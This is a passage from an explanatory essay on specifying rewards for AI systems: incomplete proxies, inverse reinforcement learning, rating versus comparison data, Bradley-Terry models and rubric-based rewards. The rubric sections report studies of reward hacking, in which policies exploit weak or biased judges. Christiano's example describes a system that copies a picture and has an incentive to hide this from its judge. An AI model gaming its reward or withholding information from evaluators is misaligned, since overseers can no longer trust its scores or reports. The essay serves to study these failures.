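| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system helps by taking from plentiful attributes and adding to scarce ones. After the midpoint, the same trade does harm, although the proxy keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true utility eventually fell below its starting value, whichever two attributes the proxy contained.

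They prove two general results for any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it includes. If the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could take a little more from an omitted attribute and give it to one that counts. This need not be a disaster, since the lowest value may be tolerable. The stronger theorem says that true utility will end up below any level u that one cares to name, under two conditions:

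- For every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level is compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far is enough depends on u and on the proxy.

The theorem holds for any method of optimisation, but it assumes that the system pursues the proxy to its limit. The compactness condition is both necessary and sufficient for the guarantee. This condition holds, for example, when each attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it uses, given some technical assumptions. The second condition explains why the loss in the table is small, since diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. If the designers of a self-driving car left out passenger safety, that attribute could fall much further.

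Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how an incomplete proxy can still work. If the system can keep every omitted attribute exactly as it was, and the proxy values the included ones correctly, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. But they expect this to remain hard, because the system would have to protect many things that nobody has listed.

Their other suggestion is that the person should replace the proxy as the world changes, each time choosing the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. At the start of the table, these are revenue and quality. At the midpoint, all four attributes are equal on this measure, so it is time to stop. This approach works if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the system might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, nothing can be guaranteed, and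 the safest course is to switch it off immediately. The person no longer needs to specify a complete function, but must repeatedly judge what matters most in the current situation.

The theorems do not depend on where the proxy came from, so they also apply to a reward model fitted to comparisons if that model ignores something people care about. Comparisons remove one cause of omission, because a rater who experiences a whole ride can respond to something no designer thought to list. Comparisons do not help if the rater cannot observe the attribute or the model cannot represent it. Knox and colleagues note that traditional methods of learning rewards fixed the attributes in advance and learned only the weights, so designers still had to choose the attributes. Neural networks may avoid that limitation.

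*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* concludes that natural ways of simplifying a reward function often let a system raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A proxy must meet demanding standards to be safe to optimise, so the paper suggests treating learned reward functions as aids to training a policy instead of full specifications of what people want.

### What behaviour leaves open

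If people cannot write the function down, perhaps a system could infer it from their behavior, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Mindermann and Armstrong model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and many different pairs of p and R produce the same policy.

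Take someone who nearly always wins at chess. At least four accounts predict exactly the same moves:

- The person wants to win and plans well.
- The person wants to lose and plans as badly as the winner plans well.
- The person wants nothing and would play these moves whatever the reward.
- The person wants only to make the moves they actually make, and takes the most rewarding move at each turn.

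The second account, the anti-rational one, pairs −R with a planner −p, which does for any reward function what p would do for its negative. Applying −p to −R therefore gives p(R), the original policy. More observation cannot help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A cautious policy that is acceptable under every account does not exist either. For any policy, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have.

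When theories fit equally well, scientists often pick the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Every pair contains enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. The accounts in which the person wants nothing, or wants only to do what they do, add little to the policy, so they are close to this minimum. The anti-rational account can be written by adding little more than two minus signs to the sensible one.

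The sensible account is probably longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account must treat this effect as a bias, not a preference, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Parts of this argument are not proved. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest, so the result covers only languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. The claim that the sensible account is complex is a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational and change their minds when an issue is framed differently.

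Still, people work out what others want all the time and often agree about it. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share some assumptions that do not come from observation, and call these *normative assumptions*. They hope that a few of these, together with enough data, would let a system infer the rest. Armstrong's later proposal to start from people's mental models adds an assumption of this kind.

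Fitting scores to comparisons also requires an assumption that people usually choose the option with the higher hidden score. If we reverse the sign of every score and assume that people usually choose the lower one, the Bradley-Terry model fits the data equally well. The reversed model is implausible because people who are asked which holiday is better usually name the one they think is better. The original assumption is much less secure when a system only has data on how someone plays, eats or spends money, because that person was not trying to answer a question about their preferences.

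### Reward functions that experts wrote

People who write reward numbers themselves can end up ranking outcomes in an order they would probably reject. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. For nine of the reward functions, they could estimate the total reward for a car that stays parked, one that crashes halfway to its destination and one that arrives safely. Presumably everyone would rather leave the car parked than crash it, but seven of the nine functions gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. One of the seven was for a racing game, where ordinary safety standards don't apply.

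The function used with CARLA, a driving simulator, shows how this can happen. It gave 1 point for each metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for a collision that caused total damage, and up to 2 points each for leaving the lane and driving on the pavement. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashed halfway would score about 501 points, while a parked car would score none.

The remaining two functions did give the crash the lowest total, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk they would tolerate. The method is von Neumann and Morgenstern's tipping point in reverse, starting with the utilities and solving for the probability. One function, for crossing a junction, gave about −10.1 for a crash, −1 for staying put and 0.8 for arriving. The tipping point p satisfies

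−1 = 0.8 × p − 10.1 × (1 − p),

so p is about 0.835. By this function, a car that crashes on nearly one trip in six is as good as a car that never moves. The trips are only about 20 metres long, so this comes to one collision every 0.11 kilometres. The other function's tipping point was one collision every 1.02 kilometres. Even that would approve of a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers, by the researchers' rough estimate.

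Designers may have chosen some of these numbers more for convenience than because they couldn't say what matters. If crashes carry a heavy penalty, a system that cannot yet drive may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues argue that the true reward function should reflect the real tolerance for risk, and that designers can add a separate, temporary reward to help early in training. None of the eight closely studied papers that used such extra rewards described them separately from the true reward.

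The test applied to the seven functions was a comparison. Knox and colleagues note that people find it difficult to score trips in a way that is consistent with utility theory, but can sometimes easily judge one trip better than another. People can prefer the parked car without calculating anything, yet most of the functions failed to reflect that preference.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled study with a far simpler task. They asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to set rewards for an agent in a small grid. The agent was supposed to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it was at the food and not thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward function needed four numbers, one for each combination of hunger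 and thirst. Even so, 53% of the participants submitted numbers that failed to encode the task, because for some positions of the food and water the policy with the highest reward was not the intended one.

One participant rewarded an agent with 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Each number seems reasonable as a rating of that condition, but together they make it best for the agent to stand at the water and drink forever, because the 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty adds up over time. Most participants (83%) chose numbers by asking how good each condition was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Raters who compare isolated moments could make the same mistake, which is partly a reason to have them judge whole episodes.

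Participants could have used a correct function that gives 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. Every algorithm on offer could learn from it, yet 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties, which made the function worse. Because people could have written a correct function, this case supports the defenders of explicit functions where success is easy to measure. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that for many tasks it is hard to say what success is, and that they tested only one domain.

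They also found that trial and error is a poor way to choose a reward function. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had used it to design their latest one. The researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them did the task, then repeated the ranking with a different discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The correlation between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was only 0.07. A function may therefore look good because it suits one training set-up, even if it does not express the task well. In the study with 30 participants, 15 of the 22 people to whom this test applied had tried a function that did much better with at least one standard algorithm than the function they submitted. One participant abandoned a function that scored 138,092 with such an algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031.

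### Using comparisons to set the weights

More recent studies have helped designers by checking their numbers against comparisons. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how often a reward function orders pairs of trips, or of gambles over trips, as a person does. If there are no ties, the measure is

(agreements − disagreements) / (number of pairs),

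so a function that agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs scores 0.6. They tested it on 11 practitioners who had to choose between reward functions for the hunger-and-thirst task. Seeing the measure increased the rate at which they chose functions that trained good policies by 41%, and it reduced the mental effort they reported.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting eight weights from scratch, for a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. All of them could watch 15 pairs of clips in which an expert had marked the better flight, and could see the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six of them also saw the agreement score. Landers trained with those six people's final functions touched down on the target in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other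 five people. The difference is large, but the groups were tiny, and the spread of results in the group of five implies that one person's function worked almost every time while the other four functions almost never worked.

Even with the score, people adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues considered this too laborious and then trained reward models directly on the comparisons.

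*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) tries to keep the function explicit while avoiding the most common design errors. The designer describes the task and follows a guided process to work out which outcomes matter. An algorithm then selects a low-cost set of reward terms that covers these outcomes with little duplication. The terms refer to the objectives themselves rather than to behaviour that might help achieve them. This is meant to prevent mistakes such as rewarding a car for staying in the centre of its lane.

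If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the designer can infer the weights from comparisons. A preference for A over B rules out every set of weights that gives B the higher total. Each further answer can rule out more, until the remaining sets are similar enough that the designer can use any of them. The designer then doesn't have to invent weights, but still has to make sure that the list of features leaves out nothing important.

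## The case for asking people to score behaviour directly

Someone can read an AI agent's email to a hotel and give it 5 out of 7 without listing the features of a good email, let alone ranking every possible holiday. People score essays and restaurants every day. Defenders of direct scoring propose collecting many such scores for concrete pieces of behaviour and training a system to earn higher ones.

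Scores are already in the numerical form that reinforcement learning needs, and they are often easy to collect. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that people who use a product give likes and clicks to single responses as they go, whereas a comparison requires them to read several responses and choose. The number of judgments also grows more slowly with scoring than with pairwise comparison. Scoring 16 responses takes 16 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 120. *HelpSteer* (2023), which describes NVIDIA's dataset of rated responses, gives this as a reason for preferring ratings.

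### Live feedback from a trainer

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method called TAMER, in which a person watches an agent at work and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program keeps a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the signal the trainer would give for action a in situation s. In the simplest version the prediction is a weighted sum w·f, where f is a list of features of the situation and the action. When the trainer sends a signal h, the program corrects the weights in proportion to its error:

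w ← w + α·(h − w·f)·f,

where α sets the size of the correction. The agent then takes whichever action has the highest predicted signal. If the trainer presses nothing, the model stays as it is, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

A TAMER agent does not add up predicted signals over the future, as ordinary reinforcement learning would. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so the signal is a complete judgment of the action. Treating it this way avoids the error that left an agent drinking forever in Booth and colleagues' experiment. The agent also makes the trainer's preferred choice as long as Ĥ correctly ranks the actions available in each situation, regardless of how far apart their scores are.

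Nine people trained agents to play Tetris by scoring their behaviour. After two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. Most earlier programs that learned from the game's own score had cleared almost nothing by that point, although one reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. In a second task, a simulated car had to climb a hill by rocking back and forth. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so the program spread each piece of feedback over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the fifteen who had one. In small tasks, then, ordinary people can supply numbers that help an agent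 learn quickly at first, though not reach the best final performance.

### Reward models fitted to ratings

For language models, developers usually collect a sample of ratings and fit a reward model to it. Given prompts xᵢ, responses yᵢ and ratings sᵢ, say from 1 to 7, they choose the model r̂ that minimises the squared error

Σᵢ (r̂(xᵢ, yᵢ) − sᵢ)².

If three people give the same response a 4, a 5 and a 6, the best prediction is their average, 5. Averaging makes sense only if the ratings are cardinal.

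In NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, people rate each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues argue in *HelpSteer2* (2024) that a separate rating for verbosity helps the model distinguish a long response from a good one. They had at least three people, from a pool of about 1,000, rate each response. Agreement about helpfulness was initially 0.465, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.791 after they clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters and dropped responses on which people strongly disagreed. They discarded about half of the annotations, so part of the improvement comes from removing disagreement.

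The final dataset had only 10,681 prompts with two responses each. The largest reward model trained on it chose the better response in 92.0% of cases on RewardBench, a test made up of pairs in which one response is known to be better. This was the highest score at the time. To turn the ratings into a single reward, Wang and colleagues used

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

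These weights were chosen because they best separated the better responses from the worse ones on RewardBench's prompts, so comparisons helped to set them even in a method built on scores.

In a follow-up study, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of data using the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated both responses to each prompt, then said which was better and by how much. A model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best Bradley-Terry model trained only on the comparisons scored 92.7. A model trained first on the ratings and then on the comparisons reached 94.1, after a further step that extrapolated from the changes made in training. The first two scores are too close to favour either kind of data.

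The ratings missed some differences. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's next dataset of this kind, which contains more than 40,000 graded comparisons instead of ratings.

### Comparing answers to different questions

Ratings can show that a response to one prompt is better than a response to a different prompt, which comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves the differences between those scores unchanged, so a Bradley-Terry model could give 4 to a poor answer to one question and 2 to a good answer to another, and still fit the comparisons equally well.

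Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested whether this matters in practice. They trained versions of a reward model on groups of four rated responses. Every version learned the differences within each group, but only some also learned the group's correct average rating. Each version then selected the best 30% of responses from a pool covering 1,123 prompts. For the larger of two model sizes, the version with the correct averages selected responses that people had rated 0.118 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those selected by a version with no averages. But the latter was slightly better at ordering two responses to the same prompt, with 76.1% accuracy against 75.3%.

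The absolute level of the scores matters when a developer chooses examples from many prompts. It matters less in many current training methods, which sample several answers to one prompt and compare each answer's reward with the group's average, because adding the same amount to every reward in the group doesn't change those comparisons.

Cancelling can even be an advantage. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, model the average score for response a to prompt x as f(x, a) + b(x), where b(x) is an effect of the prompt alone. Raters might, for example, give higher marks to every answer to an interesting question. If b follows no pattern that the reward model can represent, fitting the scores directly can distort f. The alternative is to fit the difference between the scores r and r′ of two responses to the same prompt, by minimising

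[(f(x, a) − f(x, a′)) − (r − r′)]².

This removes b but can make the estimate of f noisier, and Lee and colleagues prove that neither method is always better when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Both methods start from scores, which is a good argument for scoring, because a developer who has scores can subtract them later, while one who has only comparisons within prompts cannot recover the levels.

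### Rubrics

An examiner often marks an essay against a list of criteria instead of giving it a single overall impression. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned this practice into a training method. Each prompt has its own *rubric*, a list of 7 to 20 weighted criteria. A language model acts as the judge and decides whether a response meets each criterion (cⱼ = 1) or not (cⱼ = 0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

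r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ.

The weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Suppose a rubric for a travel question treats the total price as essential, the connection time as important, a hotel suggestion as optional and making up a flight number as a pitfall. A reply that leaves out only the connection time scores 2.2/2.9, about 0.76. A reply that makes up a flight number but is otherwise perfect scores 0.69, while a truthful one that leaves out only the price scores 0.66. Few travellers would prefer the reply with the made-up flight number, so the weights matter even when every criterion is sensible.

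Experts can write the criteria themselves, or write a reference answer from which a language model derives the criteria. Either way, the judge answers narrow questions, such as whether the reply states the price, which is easier than rating the whole reply out of 10.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

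| Basis of the judge's mark | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The response alone | 23.9% |
| The response and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

HealthBench itself grades with rubrics, which probably favours models trained on them. On multiple-choice science questions, the relative improvement over marks given without a rubric was at most 7%. In all three rubric rows, the judge read the criteria and gave one mark out of 10. This worked better overall than adding up the weights, so the criteria may be useful mainly because they help a judge give a good single score.

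Developers have since extended the method to agents. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes the reward used to train an NVIDIA model to work with software tools. The reward is the share c of required criteria that the agent meets, minus a term for prohibited content. If the agent makes a forbidden change or causes an unrequested side effect, the reward becomes 0.25c − 0.25. An agent that completes the whole task but causes such a side effect gets 0, the same as one that achieves nothing and does no harm.

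### How rubrics fail

A rubric can fail because the judge applies it wrongly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model against either a weak judge or a strong one, and had three leading models check the verdicts. Every 25 training steps, they examined the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share of these that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Typical mistakes were accepting a response that met only half of a two-part requirement and giving credit for a claim that the response only implied.

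These errors do more harm when the judge accepts bad work than when it rejects good work. As *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) explains, wrongly rejecting good work can slow learning, while wrongly accepting bad work may reinforce it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, finds that rubric judges mostly err by accepting bad work.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately give a judge known biases to see when a policy starts to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* reports that policies exploited six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that changing the judge meaningfully changes the trained policy even when the rubric stays the same, so the written criteria do not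 fully determine what the system learns.

A rubric can also leave out something important, which a better judge does not fix. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments with the strong judge, leading models given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something. It is fairly easy to list the facts a good answer should contain, but much harder to list every way an answer could mislead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this kind of loss when a proxy omits something people value. All the judges were AI models, so the experiment does not show which answers doctors or patients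 would prefer.

*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric's criteria before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to specialise in one fixed list. Rubrics can also be useful despite their errors. *Checking the Checkers* cites a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but led to better policies when used for training.

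### Christiano's argument against ratings

Christiano objects that when he rates an action from 0 to 1, his judgment depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. Suppose the holiday agent books a trip for £600. The booking might deserve 0.9 if it was the cheapest option and 0.4 if an equally good trip cost £400, so a rater who sees only the booking cannot know which score to give. An evaluator with unlimited time could list the alternatives and study the system's abilities, but Christiano does not expect any evaluation process we have to do this.

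He also thinks that ratings must meet two competing demands. They must be *sensitive*, because a system has no incentive to make a small improvement that doesn't change its score. They must also be extremely *consistent*, because otherwise random variation between judgments will hide small differences.

Some illustrative figures show how demanding this is. Suppose two responses have true qualities of 0.70 and 0.71, and each rating contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the two ratings then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14, and the better response gets the higher rating with probability

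Φ(0.01 / 0.14) ≈ 0.53,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is barely better than a coin flip. To get the order right with 95% confidence, we would have to average about 540 pairs of ratings. If a direct comparison were right 70% of the time, a majority vote of 15 comparisons would be enough.

Most of this advantage comes from the assumed 70%. If people compared two responses by scoring each in their heads, with the same noise as before, they would be right only 53% of the time, and a majority vote would need about 850 comparisons. To be right 70% of the time, they must judge the difference between the responses with an error of about 0.02 instead of 0.14. That is possible if most of the error affects both responses equally, as a rater's mood or a wrong idea of the system's abilities would. But subtracting one score from the other also cancels shared error if the rater scores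 the two responses side by side. The example is therefore more an argument against judging responses in isolation than against using numbers, and only measurements of real raters can show how much of their error is shared.

Christiano expects comparisons to help most early in training, when all the outputs are bad. A rater might give every output the lowest score, and a method that compares each reward with the group's average would then have nothing to learn from. The same rater could still say which output is slightly less bad.

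### Feedback that depends on the learner

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but had not tested it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment on a closely related question in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 and 50, labelled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

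The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, some trainers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the forbidden cells, some saw an alright dog that avoided them by a slow route, and some saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the slow route. Whether trainers rewarded or punished the first step of that route depended on what the dog had done before, with an average score of 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour.

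MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected if the learner takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the total expected if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose the bad, slow and best routes are worth 0, 6 and 10. The slow route then has an advantage of 6 for a dog that usually takes the bad route, −4 for one that usually takes the best route, and 0 for one that always takes the slow route. Trainers gave that last dog −18.3 on average, so the advantage explains why the sign changed but not all of the scores. They may have been punishing the dog for failing to improve.

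Trainers often praise a good action less once the agent has learned it. TAMER treats each score as a fixed property of the action, so it can treat fading praise as a sign that the action has become worse, and the agent unlearns it. COACH, an algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues, instead uses the feedback directly to change the policy. They prove that it converges to a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour, and they used it to teach a robot five behaviours. People can therefore train a system with shifting scores, provided the algorithm treats the scores as relative to the system's current behaviour. But scores that people gave to successive versions of a system may be misleading if a developer pools them as though they shared one standard.

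### Making ratings more stable

One remedy is to anchor the scale by describing what each score means. HelpSteer's guidelines define every level of every attribute and include annotated examples. With a good anchor, a 3 means the same thing regardless of how the system behaved before. The price someone would pay for a result is also an anchored score.

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) shows why anchors matter for AI raters too. It had a language model judge conversations either in pairs or one at a time from 0 to 10. Single ratings took 2,400 model calls instead of 32,000, but they clustered between 5 and 7 unless the model was given a defined scale and told to avoid the middle. Anchors help less with sensitivity, because a five-level scale still gives many unequal responses the same score, as the 45.5% in HelpSteer2-Preference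 shows.

Developers can also correct for differences between raters by subtracting each rater's average from that person's scores and dividing by that person's standard deviation. If a strict rater averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and a generous one averages 5.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then a 4 from the first and a 6 from the second both become +1. The correction assumes that the two people rated responses of similar quality. If the generous rater saw better responses, it removes a real difference. It also doesn't correct for changes in a rater's standards from day to day.

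The closest reply to Christiano is to have people score several items side by side. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated two responses to the same prompt one after the other, and Wang and colleagues found that this gave better calibrated scores. NVIDIA later used the same idea in a reward model, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), that reads two responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and then gives each a helpfulness score and the pair a ranking score. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applies such a model to every pair of answers to a prompt, which again requires 120 judgments for 16 answers.

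Other methods try to keep the efficiency of single scores. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on image generators, uses comparisons to train the reward model, which then scores each image separately during the generator's training. Comparing each image with only a few others would also take little computation, but the reward would then depend on which others were chosen. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports that scores and comparisons of the same items often conflict, and adjusts the scores until none contradicts a comparison. These methods follow much of Christiano's advice about how to make judgments, but they still produce one number for each item.

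### What the judge needs to know

Scoring and comparing share a more basic limit, which is that the judge may miss a flaw that is hard to detect. Christiano gives the example of an AI system that is asked for an original picture but copies an existing one with some changes. The system needs to look at only one picture to make the copy, while the judge might have to consider every existing picture to discover it. Even a judge who is much smarter than the system could give the copy a high score, and could also prefer it to a clumsier but original drawing. Adding "the picture is original" to a rubric does not help if the judge cannot check it.

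For direct scoring to work, the judge must have more information than the system about what is good. The system's best prediction of the judge's score is then also its best estimate of the picture's real quality. But the system has evidence about its own action from the process that produced it, and the judge may never see that evidence.

Christiano proposes showing the judge how the system worked. This is simple if the system looked up the original while drawing, since a record of what it looked at would reveal the copying. It is much harder if the system memorised the picture during training. Developers could train the system to point out similar pictures from its training data, but an honest answer would sometimes lower its score, so the system would have an incentive to withhold the information the judge needs.

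## The case for asking people to compare and inferring the numbers

A traveller who cannot decide whether an agent's email to a hotel deserves a 4 or a 5 can often say at once which of two drafts is better. In RLHF, people usually make only these comparisons, and a statistical model infers the scores. Defenders of this method claim that comparing is easier than scoring, and that the scores needed for training can be inferred from enough comparisons. The second claim depends on a particular theory of how people choose.

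### From choices to scores

If people choose A over B 73 times in 100, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assumes that odds multiply along a chain, so the odds of A over C are the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. We can therefore give one option a score of 0 and every other option the natural logarithm of its odds against that one. The difference between any two scores is then the logarithm of the odds between them:

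log [ P(A over B) / P(B over A) ] = r(A) − r(B).

The two probabilities sum to 1, so solving for the first gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

which is the logistic function of the score gap.

If A beats B 73% of the time, the gap between their scores is log(73/27), or about 1.0. If B also beats C 73% of the time, A's score is about 2.0 above C's, and the model predicts that people will choose A over C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Asking people to compare A and C tests this prediction. If they choose A only 60% of the time, that implies a gap of 0.4, and no three scores fit all three results. With a hundred answers for each pair, chance is very unlikely to explain the mismatch, so the data refute the model.

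The fitting procedure still returns scores in this case. If each pair has the same number of answers, the best fit puts A 0.46 above B and B 0.46 above C. It predicts 61%, 61% and 72%. All three are wrong, and a developer who looks only at the scores will not notice the error. If raters judge each pair only once, nobody observes the percentages, and the error is harder to find.

To fit scores to many comparisons, a developer looks for the ones that make people's actual answers most probable. The probability of a set of independent answers is the product of their separate probabilities. Maximising this product is the same as minimising the loss

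−Σ log logistic( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) ),

where y⁺ is the response to prompt x that the rater chose and y⁻ is the one the rater rejected. Economists will recognise this as a binary logit, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. For language models, r̂ is usually a copy of the model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Each comparison pushes the two scores apart with a force equal to the probability that r̂ gave to the opposite answer. If the chosen response was already ahead by 1, the force is 0.27. If it was behind by 1, the force is 0.73, so surprising answers change the scores most.

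### Backflips from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the model, by then 65 years old, to train neural networks without showing them the true reward. Earlier researchers had trained systems on human ratings and rankings, but for much simpler tasks, and some had relied on hand-chosen features.

Three processes ran at once. A policy acted in a simulated world, and a standard algorithm adjusted it to increase the predicted reward. A program picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and showed them to a person. A third process fitted the reward model to the person's answers. People could choose either clip or call them equal, which counted as half a win for each. If they said they couldn't compare the clips, the program discarded the pair.

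The reward model gave a number to each step, and the difference between the two clips' totals determined the predicted choice. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one will beat the other. They trained several reward models on random samples of the answers, averaged the results, and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. People sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious, so the researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which limits the predicted probability of either choice to 95%.

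Most of the judges were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They took three to five seconds per answer, or between 30 minutes and five hours for a whole task. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Each task was run only once, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the eight. On a task called Ant, training on people's answers worked better than training on the answers of a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided learning better than the true reward's bonus for standing.

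Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the policy learned a good deal on most of the seven games, but it matched a policy trained on the game's own score on only some of them. On Q*bert it failed to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro it did better than a policy trained on the game's score. A car that drives at random rarely overtakes, so it earns little reward to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

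Christiano and colleagues mainly wanted to train behaviour for which no reward function existed. They gave 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and a simulated robot learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat. With 800 comparisons, another robot learned to move forward on one leg. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for a backflip, or demonstrate a backflip using the robot's joints, but people can recognise one. The comparisons were also cheap. They estimated that 5,000 would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

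The study also tested whether comparisons make worse training data than scores when both are perfectly accurate. A program that knew the true reward replaced the human judge. It reported either only which clip had the higher total or the exact totals, which the reward model fitted by squared error. The comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though exact totals contain more information. On Atari, neither version was consistently better. Christiano and colleagues think the totals were hard to predict on the robot tasks because their scale varied so much. On Atari they had already reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which removed the problem.

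This result weakens the objection that comparisons must train worse policies because each one carries less information. But it is evidence about how well networks fit different kinds of data, not about human judges, and a developer who rescaled the totals first might get a different result. Christiano and colleagues report that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, but they provide no figures.

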